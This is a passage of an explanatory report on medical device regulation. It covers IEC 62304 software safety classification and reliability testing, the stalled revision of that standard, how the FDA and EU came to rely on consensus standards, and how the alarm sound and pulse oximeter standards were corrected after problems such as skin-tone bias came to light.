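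This process might have helped with the Therac-25, since hospitals in different places were reporting similar injuries. But a note in the standard allows the manufacturer to reject a report as a misunderstanding, an error or an insignificant event, and AECL, which made the Therac-25, initially doubted that the machine could overdose anyone.

### Why developers must assume that the software fails

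The amended standard requires a company choosing a safety class to treat a dangerous software failure as certain (a probability of 1), so the company may not argue that the failure is unlikely. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, points this out in a commentary on the standard.

The rule reflects a difference between software and hardware. A valve wears out, and its maker can test a thousand valves to estimate how many will fail in a year. A programming error, by contrast, is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. To estimate the chance of failure, a company would have to know which errors remain and how often users will trigger them. The Texas overdoses, for example, depended on how quickly an operator corrected a typing mistake, a condition AECL had not anticipated. IEC 62304 excludes such estimates from the choice of class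 because its drafters found no accepted method for making them.

For example, a heated pad for patients under anaesthetic might use software to read its temperature and switch its heater on and off. If the software fails and leaves the heater on, a patient who cannot feel or move may suffer burns that need a skin graft. That is a serious injury, so under the rule the software belongs in class C.

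The company then adds a mechanical thermostat that cuts the power if the pad gets too hot, whatever the software does. Suppose that the thermostat sticks in 1 pad out of 10,000 (all the figures here are invented). For the purpose of classification, the chance that a pad overheats is:

- without the thermostat, 1;
- with the thermostat, 1 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000.

If the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, overheating no longer puts the software in class C. The software could also switch the heater off, so that the patient wakes up cold and shivering. The software falls into class B if the company considers that risk unacceptable and class A if it does not. Under the 2006 text, hardware could lower the class by only one step, so the software could not have dropped below class B.

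Without the rule, the company might have estimated that its software would fail in only 1 pad out of 100,000 and claimed a risk ten times lower than the figure above without fitting a thermostat. Under the rule, companies gain nothing from optimistic estimates and have a reason to add the kind of independent protection that AECL left out.

But the classification still depends on the manufacturer's own criteria under ISO 14971, so a stricter company might keep the same software in class C. Since 2015, the safeguard can be hardware, a separate software system, or a procedure for hospital staff, who sometimes forget to follow it.

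The Johner Institute says manufacturers also tend to misread the rule because they overlook the accompanying explanation, which limits the assumption that failure is certain to the choice of class. In the full risk analysis, a company still has to consider how likely the harm is. Treating every failure as certain there would make it hard to tell urgent risks from remote ones.

### No test of the finished software

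IEC 62304 requires companies to test their software against their own requirements, but it sets no limit on how often the finished product may fail. An assessor determines compliance by examining the documents and processes that the software's safety class requires. Of the seven kinds of content in a standard, IEC 62304 contains mostly vocabulary, process and documentation. It has no common test method that would let a buyer compare two products.

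The SW68 committee gave one reason for this when it wrote that it is "nearly impossible to measure software to determine if it meets its specifications". That overstates the difficulty. Testers can measure a good deal when the reliability target is modest, though measurement quickly gets harder as the target becomes stricter.

Suppose the maker of the heated pad wants to show that its software fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 operations, and the company runs realistic simulated operations without seeing a failure. If the true chance of failure per operation were p, the chance of completing n operations without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true chance is below p, the company needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which requires about 3/p operations.

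- For a limit of 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 operations.
- For a limit of 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 operations.

Running 300,000 three-hour operations on 100 pads would take about a year. The result would hold only if the simulations resembled real use, and any change to the software would weaken it. Testing could never have supported AECL's figure of 1 in 100 billion, because that would have required about 300 billion trials.

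A committee could therefore have written a test for a modest level of reliability in one type of device. But IEC 62304, like ISO 14971, covers too many kinds of device for a single test, and for the most dangerous devices, the practical tests would prove too little.

The case for regulating the development process is that a disciplined team makes fewer mistakes. In Värri, Kranz-Zuppan and de la Cruz's *IEC 62304 Ed. 2* (2019), three members of the team revising the standard use the Therac-25 to argue that testing alone cannot ensure software quality. They expect companies that adopt the standard to produce software with fewer errors. This is plausible, but they give no data comparing companies that follow the standard with those that do not.

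### How the second edition failed

The revision restarted in October 2014, before IEC had published the amendment to the first edition. Värri and colleagues describe a team that wanted to extend the standard from medical devices to all "health software", including hospital records systems and health apps. The team otherwise hoped to avoid major changes, because these would have forced companies to retrain their staff, and regulators might have rejected a text that seemed to lower the level of safety.

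The wider scope brought in people with different needs. ISO's health informatics committee, TC 215, became the IEC subcommittee's partner. TC 210, which had helped write the first edition, received drafts only for information and comment.

The project then went through three votes at the enquiry stage:

- **February 2018.** The draft did not win approval. The team revised it and circulated another committee draft in January 2019, according to the officers' note in IEC's *Health software* (2019).
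- **October to December 2019.** IEC put a second draft to the vote. It passed in IEC but failed in ISO and in CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, as the officers reported in the next draft, available as iTeh Standards' *Health software*.
- **January to March 2021.** IEC and ISO members voted on a third draft, IEC's *Health software* (2021). The project's status changed to "withdrawn" around the turn of 2021 to 2022.

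The officers' notes do not include vote counts or list the countries that voted against. The 2019 vote shows how joint projects can make consensus harder to reach, because approval in one organisation did not make up for rejection in another.

Risk management was one of the main disputes, according to the surviving accounts. The first edition required every manufacturer to follow ISO 14971, but the draft that Värri and colleagues described required this only where a software failure could contribute to a hazardous situation. They were still working through about fifty pages of comments and expected the discussion to "converge to a conclusion" that most national bodies could approve.

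The Johner Institute criticised the draft for letting companies justify an alternative to ISO 14971 while still requiring them to control risks according to that standard. It also objected to a separate clause on security risks, which companies might read as requiring a second risk management system. These objections suggest how hard it was to write one text for both device makers, who already used ISO 14971, and makers of records software, who often did not, though they do not prove why any country voted no.

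The committee made concessions before the 2021 vote. It dropped a separate clause on usability, replaced the term "safety classification" with "process rigor level", and deferred some comments to a later revision. Christian Kaestner, who has worked on the standard since 2013, says in Jama Software's webinar *IEC 62304 Edition 2* that the attempt to revise it still stalled because key stakeholders could not reach consensus. The attempt had lasted about seven years, more than twice the 36 months ISO and IEC normally allow.

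### The current revision

The first edition and its 2015 amendment remain in force. The failed project left a design specification of two or three pages, which now guides a new attempt at the second edition. Most national committees accept the specification, though not all like it. Kaestner says the team is reluctant to depart from it in case the project stops again.

The new plan keeps the wider scope and reduces the three classes to two levels. Level I roughly corresponds to class A, and Level II to classes B and C. It also drops the binding references to ISO 14971, since health software outside medical devices may not need them. Some members of the German committee have discussed using a company's development plan to restore the distinction between B and C within Level II.

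The plan would also change the rule on probability. According to Kaestner and Furlong's *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, companies would assume that the software certainly contains defects, but they could assign a lower likelihood to the resulting failures if they could justify it. If they could not quantify that likelihood, they would have to assume the highest level. This is more accurate, because a defect may go years without causing a failure. But it would let companies argue again that a dangerous failure is unlikely, and much would depend on which justifications assessors accepted. The drafters have put much of their recent effort into an annex explaining "worst case", "unlikely" and "negligible harm".

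Under the draft text published by BSI, conformity would still depend on inspecting documents. But companies would have to do more under both levels, including some architectural design even for the least risky software. Level II would also require static code review, in which reviewers examine the code without running it.

The 2025 committee draft drew nearly 1,500 comments. The project had 71 experts at the time of Kaestner and Furlong's webinar, about 20 of them active. Kaestner estimated, not entirely seriously, that if three people discussed each comment for five minutes, it would take a combined 47 working days of their time.

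In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the working group planned to issue a second committee draft within weeks. IEC forecast publication in October 2028, but the institute expected the final vote in 2028 and thought publication in 2029, 23 years after the first edition, was more realistic.

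## How US and European regulators came to rely on these standards

ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 matter to device makers largely because regulators accept them. The FDA wrote almost no standards of its own for two decades, then came to depend on those written by committees. European governments decided in 1985 to leave technical detail to standards bodies, five years before they adopted their first directive on medical devices.

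### The standards the FDA did not write

Congress passed the first comprehensive US law on medical devices in 1976, after reports linked at least 16 deaths to a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield. The law sorted devices into three classes. Class I devices needed only general rules, such as those on labelling and manufacturing, while class III devices needed FDA approval before sale. Class II was for devices that needed more than the general rules and were understood well enough for someone to write a performance standard.

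By 1984 class II held more than 1,000 types of device, and the FDA had not issued a standard for any of them, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). The agency's acting commissioner explained why to a House subcommittee that February. Based on its experience with standards for products that emit radiation, the FDA needed about 40 person-years to develop one standard and another 23 every year to enforce it. At that rate, standards for 1,000 types of device would take 40,000 person-years to develop and a permanent staff of 23,000 to enforce. The agency would also have to keep revising the standards as technology advanced.

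The FDA was asking Congress to release it from the duty, so it had a reason to give a high estimate of the cost. But a year earlier, another House subcommittee had called a standard for every class II device a "practical impossibility", even as it accused the agency of "bureaucratic neglect" and complained that it had not begun to develop the standards.

The FDA's chief counsel thought the law required the agency to work its way down the list until every type had a standard. The Health Industry Manufacturers Association disagreed, arguing that class II devices might need performance standards but that the FDA did not have to issue them itself. Congress later adopted something close to the industry's idea.

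In the meantime, most class II devices reached the market through a notification called a 510(k). The maker had to show that its device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. In the early years, that meant tracing the comparison back to a device from before 1976, and the FDA had never systematically reviewed the safety of those devices. In 1990 Congress made performance standards optional and let the FDA use other "special controls", such as patient registries and guidelines. Two decades later, the Institute of Medicine reported that only about 15% of class II types had a special control.

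### One subclause in 21 years

In May 1997, the FDA issued what it called the first mandatory performance standard for a medical device. *Establishment of a Performance Standard for Electrode Lead Wires and Patient Cables* (1997) covered the wires that connect a patient to equipment such as a heart monitor. If the metal end of a wire is exposed, someone can push it into a power source by mistake and electrocute the patient.

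Standards bodies and safety organisations had already tried to end the hazard of unprotected electrode lead wires. In its proposed rule, the FDA (1995) noted that some manufacturers were still selling them as replacements for older equipment. Medtronic, Bard and 3M nevertheless opposed a compulsory standard, according to The Gray Sheet's *Electrode lead wire reg based on international standards sought by device manufacturers*. Medtronic wanted companies to certify that they met a voluntary standard whenever the FDA reviewed a device. This would have done little about wires already on sale, which were a large part of the problem.

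The FDA went ahead with a compulsory rule, but its performance standard consisted of one subclause that a committee had written. *21 C.F.R. Part 898* (1997) requires connectors to comply with subclause 56.3(c) of IEC 601-1, the international safety standard for medical electrical equipment, and to be tested by the method in that subclause. Even though the FDA did not write the technical content, it took three years to get from the first notice to the final rule. The rule took another year to come into force because *21 USC 360d* normally requires a wait of at least a year.

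The episode shows a limit of voluntary standards. Careful companies may follow a standard without pressure, but companies that ignore it can still create hazards, and only a regulator can compel them to comply.

### Declarations of conformity

In the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, signed in 1996, Congress told federal agencies to use consensus standards. The FDA had used them informally since the 1970s, according to a blog post by the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2024). The FDA Modernization Act of 1997 then allowed the agency to formally recognise standards and companies to submit declarations of conformity to them.

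The FDA can recognise a committee's standard far more quickly than it can issue a mandatory one, which requires it to publish a proposal, invite comments and answer them. To recognise a standard, it only has to publish a notice. According to a set of FDA slides, the notice takes effect immediately, with no comment period beforehand. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added a 60-day target for answering requests for recognition and a duty to publish reasons.

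The FDA checks how a standards body works as well as what it writes. *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2020) lists five attributes of such a body: openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus. Balance means that a broad range of parties take part and no single interest dominates. This test seems fairly forgiving, because the FDA recognises the 2019 edition of ISO 14971 even though manufacturers held 36 of the 58 places on the American group for that edition. A majority of seats does not prove that manufacturers dominated the group's decisions, but an agency would probably struggle to detect domination from a body's written procedures.

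The slides, which are undated, give a total of about 1,190 recognised standards. Epstein Becker Green counted 1,671 in the FDA's database on 20 September 2024 and 1,552 three weeks later. The total can fall because the agency removes standards it no longer recognises.

Few of the recent additions are for software. The law firm's analysis found no growth in software standards, which its author had hoped to see because of digital health and AI. The FDA's *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards, Recognition List Number* (2026), published that August, has 35 new entries. Thirty-one are for dentistry, and one, on how to represent data on sleep and physical activity, is for software. A single list is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows that recognition depends on what committees have produced, which may not be what a regulator most needs.

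It is harder to say how much companies use the system. *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data*, Maisel's analysis for the Institute of Medicine, covers 48,402 notifications that the FDA cleared between 1996 and 2009. Only 3.0% were "abbreviated" notifications, the type designed for companies that rely on FDA guidance, a special control or a recognised standard, while 80.9% were traditional. Companies can also declare conformity in a traditional notification, so the 3.0% figure doesn't measure how many used standards. It does suggest that few relied mainly on standards to make their case.

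The FDA does not treat conformity as proof of safety either. In its catalogue entry for the database, it warns that conformity alone "may not always be a sufficient basis for regulatory decisions" (FDA, 2021).

### What the FDA refused in ISO 10993-1

ISO 10993-1 explains how to assess whether the materials in a medical device could harm the body, for example by irritating the skin or damaging genes. ISO published a new edition in November 2025 after enough countries voted in favour. The United States cast a rare "no" in the final ballot, according to a workshop notice from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs.

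In May 2026 the FDA recognised most of the new edition of ISO 10993-1 but refused two parts of it, according to *The FDA's Recognition of ISO 10993-1:2025* (2026) by NAMSA, a company that tests medical devices.

The standard lets a company treat the risk from a skin-contact device as low if its materials have a history of safe use in consumer products or medical devices with similar contact. In one refusal, the FDA struck out the words "consumer products or" because its own guidance accepts only certain materials on this basis. A company therefore cannot skip testing a sensor's plastic backing just because people have long worn the same plastic in watch straps. It has to check whether the material is on the FDA's list.

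The FDA's other refusal covered all of clause 6.9, on how to estimate biological risk. The FDA said the clause conflicts with the parts of ISO 14971 on estimating, evaluating and controlling risk, but gave no further detail. In the FDA's view, then, one ISO committee had approved a text that contradicted another's, even though each committee had reached consensus. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, advises that companies may need to rely on existing FDA guidance when estimating biological risks.

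The FDA had used the same power before, when it declined to recognise a table in an earlier text in the ISO 10993 series because the table was inconsistent with agency guidance.

The FDA can also reject an entire standard if it would not help satisfy any legal requirement. A company may still follow a rejected standard and send the FDA its full results, but it cannot reduce the paperwork by submitting a declaration of conformity.

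Partial recognition leaves companies with differences between the standard and the FDA's guidance. The new edition calls for an evaluation of genetic damage for every device in prolonged contact with the body, while the guidance calls for it only for some of them. The guidance also includes fever caused by a device's materials, which the standard's tables leave out. NAMSA suggests that a cautious company could evaluate everything listed in either set of tables, though it would then pay for some work that only one of the two documents calls for.

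### Test laboratories and the 2026 quality regulation

A declaration of conformity is reliable only if the tests behind it are. In 2020 the FDA began piloting the Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment, under which approved accreditation bodies assess test laboratories. Congress gave the scheme a permanent legal basis in 2022. It is voluntary and covers tests of biological safety and of the basic safety of electrical equipment. If a company uses an accredited laboratory, the FDA expects to ask fewer questions about how the laboratory carried out its tests. This moves some of the checking from the agency's reviewers to outside organisations.

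The FDA went further with ISO 13485, the quality management standard, by making it compulsory. A revised regulation that took effect on 2 February 2026 incorporates the standard's 2016 edition by reference and adds some FDA requirements. It replaced most of a quality regulation that the agency had written itself in 1996. The FDA still does its own inspections, and a private certificate of conformity does not exempt a company from them.

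The regulation cites a specific edition of ISO 13485, so a new edition will not change US law until the FDA amends the rule. This keeps a standards committee from rewriting the agency's regulation, but US requirements could fall behind the international standard while the FDA goes through another rule-making.

### Europe's New Approach

Early European Community directives set out technical specifications product by product, and every member state had to agree to them, so progress was slow. In May 1985 the member states' governments adopted a resolution known as the New Approach. Under it, legislators write only the essential requirements, such as that a device must not endanger patients, and standards bodies work out the technical detail. Products that meet those standards are presumed to meet the essential requirements, a rule known as the presumption of conformity.

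The medical device directives of the 1990s used this model, and the 2017 Medical Device Regulation kept it. The Commission issues a standardisation request, which sets out the standards it wants and the deadlines. It consults the member states before issuing the request, and the standards bodies can decline it. CEN and CENELEC turned down the first request under the Medical Device Regulation in 2020 and accepted a revised one in 2021. The Commission has used the same procedure for the AI Act.

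In Europe, private organisations also do much of the checking. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, which it chooses and pays. National authorities supervise the notified bodies and police products on the market. In the United States, FDA staff generally review the 510(k) notification themselves. A European standard therefore has to guide a private assessor as well as the manufacturer, and a vague clause gives both more room for interpretation.

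One text can serve both the US and European systems. The final draft of the new ISO 10993-1 (ISO, 2025) includes an annex that relates the European version to the requirements of the Medical Device Regulation. The Commission's objections to ISO 14971 appeared in annexes of this kind in 2012.

### Who owns a standard that has become law?

CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose national members hold copyright in the standards and sell them. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made this arrangement harder to defend.

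The first began with a youth centre in Dublin that James Elliott Construction built on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The floors and walls cracked because the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the builder sued. The rock was supposed to meet a harmonised standard, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret it. The Court normally interprets EU law and the acts of EU institutions, but CEN is not an EU institution.

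In *James Elliott* (2016) the Court held that it could interpret the harmonised standard at issue because such standards form part of EU law. A private body had written the text, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and published its reference in the Official Journal, which gave it legal effects. The Court also held that the presumption of conformity, which could help a product onto the market, did not bind a national court deciding whether goods sold under a contract were of adequate quality.

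The judgment raised the question of why people should have to buy harmonised standards to read them if they are part of the law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org in the US and Right to Know in Ireland, asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021.

In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions, finding an "overriding public interest" in disclosure, as Fortuna reported in *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies' funding*. Michael Veale, a professor at University College London, told Fortuna that the full set of standards behind a law can cost hundreds of euros. The applicants' lawyers predicted a "full reset" of the European system, while CEN and CENELEC said the judgment did not call their copyright into question. CEN and CENELEC's reading is fair, because the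 Court ruled on access to documents and did not strike down copyright. But sales help pay for the committees' work, and it is harder to sell a document that anyone can request for free.

Veale also pointed out that the ruling did not change how committees write standards. When the final text is published, a patient group can read what a manufacturer must do, but cannot learn from it who argued against a stricter clause.

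In a similar US dispute, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that Public.Resource.Org could post, free of charge and for non-commercial purposes, standards that regulations incorporate by reference. Whether such standards can be posted freely now matters more to device makers because the FDA's quality regulation depends on the text of ISO 13485.

### What regulators gained and gave up

The FDA gained a great deal of expert labour that other people paid for. It estimated that each standard took 40 person-years to write, which would put the total for 1,671 standards at nearly 67,000 person-years. This calculation is crude, because many of the standards are short test methods for a single material. But the FDA, which the Institute of Medicine described as chronically underfunded by Congress, could not have supplied even a tenth of that labour. Regulators also gained standards that manufacturers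 could use in several countries.

In return, regulators gave up much of their control over which standards exist and when they change. The American public lost a formal chance to comment before the FDA adopts a standard, although a national standards body may invite comments on the draft. Anyone can comment afterwards, and the FDA considers those comments when deciding whether to amend its list, but by then companies can already use the standard. For most hazards, a recognised standard remains optional, as protected lead wires were until May 1998.

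Regulators can try to recover some control by joining the committees. Members of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum took part unevenly because they lacked time and staff. The forum has published recommendations on how regulators can contribute more effectively and how committees can write standards suitable for regulatory use. The need for this advice suggests that many standards are not suitable as written. A reviewer can check little against a standard that is full of recommendations or that sets a test without a pass mark.

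A regulator that sits on a standards committee can improve the text for every country at once, before companies have redesigned anything around it. But its staff have to attend for years, and they can be outvoted. The dispute over ISO 10993-1 suggests that a regulator can make up for this by refusing to accept parts of the finished standard. The United States lost the ballot, and the FDA then rejected some passages, which it could do without anyone's agreement. It is an inference that those passages were behind the US "no" vote.

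Refusal comes late, splits the market, and can only remove text, so it cannot add an important hazard that a committee left out. The regulator also needs something to use instead. The FDA could fall back on its own guidance and on ISO 14971, and the Commission could compare ISO 14971 with the wording of the directives. A regulator with no rules or expertise of its own would have found it much harder to say what was wrong with either text.

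This expertise depends partly on participating in standards work. In early 2025 a freeze on communications kept the FDA out of international standards groups, according to Citeline's *US FDA's Absence Raises Concerns In International Standards Development*. One expert told RAPS that the agency at first "walked away from standards entirely". It later returned to listen to discussions of ISO's quality management standard for medical devices, but was not voting. A regulation making the 2016 edition of that standard compulsory for US device makers was due to take effect within a year.

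## Alarm sounds and pulse oximeters: technical requirements tested after publication

ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 leave most technical decisions to manufacturers, so they contain little that an outside researcher can test. Some medical standards are more specific. IEC 60601-1-8 provides alarm sounds for medical equipment, and ISO 80601-2-61 limits the error of pulse oximeters, which usually clip onto a finger and estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. Researchers later found that clinicians could not reliably recognise the alarm sounds, and that an oximeter could meet the error limit and still give falsely reassuring readings for people with dark skin. The committees eventually changed both standards.

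### Alarms that clinicians could not identify

A patient in intensive care may be connected to a ventilator, a heart monitor and several infusion pumps, all with alarms. If every manufacturer invents its own sounds, a nurse who moves to another hospital has to learn a new set. A shared set avoids this and works in any language. *Re-Sounding Alarms*, a review of alarm design, points out that shared sounds also let staff know what is wrong without worrying the patient.

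IEC 60601-1-8, first published in 2003, with a second edition in 2006, offered short melodies that indicated the source of an alarm. Each alarm could signal two levels of urgency. Manufacturers widely adopted the melodies.

*Capturing the attentional response to clinical auditory alarms* traces the early standard's design guidelines to Roy Patterson's research on masking, in which one sound makes another of similar pitch inaudible. The alarm melodies came out of a long series of investigations into how an alarm can indicate its source, according to *On the Role of Auditory Feedback in Robot-Assisted Movement Training after Stroke*, a review that also covers medical alarms. Patterson's work concerned whether a nurse would hear an alarm, but she also has to remember what it means.

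Sanderson, Wee, Lacherez and colleagues, among others, tested whether people could learn the melodies, which proved hard to learn and recognise. *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy* attributes this partly to the technology of the time, but adds that the melodies were more alike than they needed to be even within those limits. *Development and Validation of an Algorithm* cites five studies to support its statement that caregivers cannot reliably identify alarm sounds. It describes software that identifies alarms automatically, using the predictable structure that IEC 60601-1-8 specifies. That uniformity probably also made the sounds harder for people to tell apart.

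Sanderson and colleagues suggested conveying urgency through pitch, speed or timbre instead of melody, and Edworthy and colleagues ran a study to validate the idea. Researchers also tried auditory icons, sounds that resemble what they stand for, such as a heartbeat for a heart problem. *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* found that auditory icons performed better than the older tonal alarms, probably because a melody doesn't resemble a problem such as a falling heart rate, so staff have to memorise the link.

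IEC amended the standard in 2012 but kept the melodies. It fixed the problem in a second amendment in 2020, 17 years after the first edition, by telling manufacturers to use auditory icons in preference to tonal alarms.

The 2020 text still supplies a design solution, but it now also includes the evidence for the icons and a method for comparing other sounds with them. A manufacturer can claim conformity for its own alarms if they outperform the standard's on the measures provided. This is useful because voice warnings have outperformed auditory icons in some studies.

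The amendment does not replace the monitors already in hospitals or reduce the number of alarms. *User-Centered Redesign of Monitoring Alarms* links frequent alarms of little clinical relevance to alarm fatigue, in which staff become desensitised and respond late. This may happen even to a nurse who recognises every sound on the ward.

### How an oximeter can pass on average

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger and estimates the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Skin pigment, poor circulation, cold skin and nail polish can all affect how much light gets through.

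To test an oximeter, researchers lower the oxygen in the blood of healthy adult volunteers in stages, from close to 100% to about 70%. At each stage they compare the oximeter's reading, called SpO₂, with the saturation of a sample of arterial blood, called SaO₂. They then combine all the differences from all the volunteers into one figure, the accuracy root mean square, or Arms:

Arms = √[sum of (SpO₂ − SaO₂)² ÷ number of paired readings]

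Squaring makes large errors count for more and stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. The 2017 edition of ISO 80601-2-61 allowed an Arms of up to 4 percentage points, and the FDA's 2013 guidance allowed up to 3.

Suppose that a company tests a new oximeter on ten volunteers, eight with light skin and two with dark skin, and takes the same number of readings from each. (These figures are invented.)

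| Volunteers | Error in each reading | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 with light skin | 1 point too high or 1 point too low, equally often | 1 |
| 2 with dark skin | Always 5 points too high | 25 |
| All 10 | | (8 × 1 + 2 × 25) ÷ 10 = 5.8 |

The Arms is the square root of 5.8, or about 2.4 points, so the oximeter passes both limits. Yet it shows 92% when a patient with dark skin has a true saturation of 87%, which is low enough to need attention.

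Testing more people with dark skin would help, but not enough. With five volunteers in each group, the average squared error rises to 13 and the Arms to 3.6 points, which is over the FDA's limit but within ISO's. To find the fault reliably, the company has to calculate the average error, or bias, separately for people with different skin tones.

### The evidence from laboratories and hospitals

The fault was known long before 2020. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarises criticism of the FDA's plans by Lipnick, Ehie, Igaga and colleagues, who say researchers first reported nearly 40 years ago that oximeters performed less well on darker skin. In 2005 Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus published a study of skin pigment and accuracy at low oxygen levels. Their laboratory found that common oximeters from three manufacturers overestimated blood oxygen, according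 to *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters*. ISO's 2017 edition still did not require companies to determine how far bias depended on skin tone.

Sjoding and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2020 by comparing oximeter readings with arterial blood tests in the hospital records of about 10,000 patients in two groups of seriously ill adults. They looked for cases in which the oximeter showed a fairly reassuring 92% to 96% while the true saturation was below 88%. They found this in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients, according to *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case. A doctor who relied on the oximeter might have sent some of these patients home or withheld oxygen.

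The study used race in the medical record as a stand-in for skin colour, which varies widely within any racial group. But *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, based on general wards in US veterans' hospitals, also found more bias and less consistent readings in Black patients. When one of their readings matched a blood test, it was a weaker sign that later readings would be accurate.

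The consequences for health are less certain. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* covered 87,971 patients and associated hidden low oxygen with organ damage and death. This does not prove that the misleading readings caused the deaths, because poor circulation can distort a reading and can also be a sign of severe illness. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, found that oximeters probably miss low oxygen more often in Black patients than in White patients, but that there was too little evidence to draw firm conclusions about unequal clinical effects.

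Not every oximeter has the fault. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* pooled nine studies of one device, with more than 10,000 data points. The only significant difference in bias between dark and light skin was 0.28 points, at saturations between 70% and 80%.

That result is compatible with the broadest comparison of devices. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) describes tests of 34 oximeters on healthy volunteers. Eleven of the devices read higher relative to the blood tests for people with darker fingers. Only six of the 34 failed the 2017 ISO limit in groups of 24 volunteers, so at least five of those 11 passed it.

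### Twenty-four volunteers or 150

The FDA warned the public about oximeter accuracy in February 2021. In November 2022 its outside advisers recommended that oximeters be more accurate overall and proposed lowering the limit on Arms. The agency planned to publish draft guidance in fiscal 2024 but missed that target, MedTech Dive reported.

The draft, the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), came out that January. It keeps the method in the 2017 ISO standard but recommends a larger study and extra limits:

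- The company tests at least 150 healthy adults and collects at least 3,000 pairs of readings.
- It sorts the volunteers into three groups by skin tone, each with at least a quarter of the total.
- Arms is below 3 points.
- The average error differs between any two groups by less than 3.5 points at saturations from 70% to 85%, and by less than 1.5 points above that.

Another test applies the same limits to how much the error changes across a wide range of measured skin colour. The oximeter in the example, with a 5-point difference between groups, would fail this test regardless of the mix of volunteers.

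Manufacturers objected mainly to the number of volunteers the FDA wanted in each study. The revised ISO standard was going to recommend 24, and the FDA had previously recommended 10 (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders*). The Medical Device Manufacturers Association called the new figure of 150 arbitrary. It and AdvaMed, the larger trade association, warned that laboratories could not carry out so many large studies and that shortages might follow, particularly of oximeters for newborns. Both wanted the FDA to adopt the revised ISO text in full.

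The concern about laboratories is reasonable, but 24 people are too few for the limits the FDA proposed. The agency wants companies to show with 95% confidence that the difference between groups is below the limit. Suppose that an oximeter has no skin-tone bias at all, and that its average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 2 points (another invented figure). If the study finds no difference between two groups that each contain a quarter of the volunteers, the margin of error is roughly:

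- with 24 volunteers, 1.96 × 2 × √(1/6 + 1/6) = 2.3 points;
- with 150 volunteers, 1.96 × 2 × √(1/38 + 1/38) = 0.9 points.

Only the larger study can rule out a difference of 1.5 points, so a perfectly fair oximeter would fail in the smaller one. A company could test fewer people if the limit were looser or the FDA accepted less certainty, but then more of the biased oximeters would pass.

In tests of 34 oximeters, the number that passed depended heavily on these choices. Each row gives how many oximeters passed when tested on groups of 24 volunteers, including under the rules that researchers expected ISO and the FDA to adopt.

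| Rules | Oximeters that passed |
|---|---|
| ISO, 2017 | 28 |
| FDA, 2013 | 22 |
| ISO, as expected | 21 |
| FDA, as expected | 1 |

Only one device passed under the expected FDA rules, which may be partly because the groups were small. More devices passed when the groups were larger. Eighteen of the 34 could pass or fail depending on which volunteers the researchers included. A hospital can learn little from such a test about which oximeter to buy, and a small test of an AI model's abilities could have the same weakness.

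The American Medical Association thought the FDA's draft did not go far enough. It wanted companies to state on the label when tests had shown that an oximeter was inaccurate for particular groups. The draft encourages companies to report good results across skin tones but does not require them to disclose bad ones.

ISO and IEC also commented on the draft, arguing that both skin pigment and the strength of the pulse in the tissue affect accuracy (McCarty, 2025, *ISO, IEC advise against simplistic approaches to pulse ox performance*). The FDA's advisers had made a similar point in 2022. Tests on healthy volunteers may therefore miss errors that appear in very ill patients with weak circulation.

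### The 2026 edition

National bodies voted on the final draft of a new ISO 80601-2-61 between December 2025 and February 2026, and ISO published the standard in April. ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026) lowers the limit for Arms, requires more volunteers with a wider range of skin tones, and requires companies to determine how much the average error depends on skin pigment, called differential bias. A chart in the final draft shows the chance that an oximeter will score 3.0 or less, which suggests the new limit is 3 points.

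In the tests of 34 oximeters, 22 met a 3-point limit for Arms, and 21 met the expected ISO limits for both Arms and bias. If the expected ISO limit for Arms is also 3 points, the bias limit would have excluded only one more device, so it may add little.

The standard also needs a way to measure skin colour. One fingertip study, *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, found that a common scale based on visual judgement often classed people as darkly pigmented when instruments did not. A company could therefore meet a quota for dark skin without testing many people who had it. The final draft, included in the catalogue entry for ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), defines a measure called the individual typology angle:

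ITA = arctan[(L* − 50) ÷ b*] × 180 ÷ π

L* is the skin's lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and b* is its position on a scale from blue to yellow. Skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 15 has an angle of 45°. Skin with the same b* but an L* of 30 has an angle of about −53°. The FDA's draft uses the same measure and recommends that at least half of the darkest group have an angle of −50° or lower.

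The two sets of rules do not yet match. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* web page still describes the 2025 guidance as a draft, and the 2013 guidance stays in place until the agency finalises the new one. The FDA's August 2026 list of newly recognised standards did not include the new ISO edition.

### Why the corrections took so long

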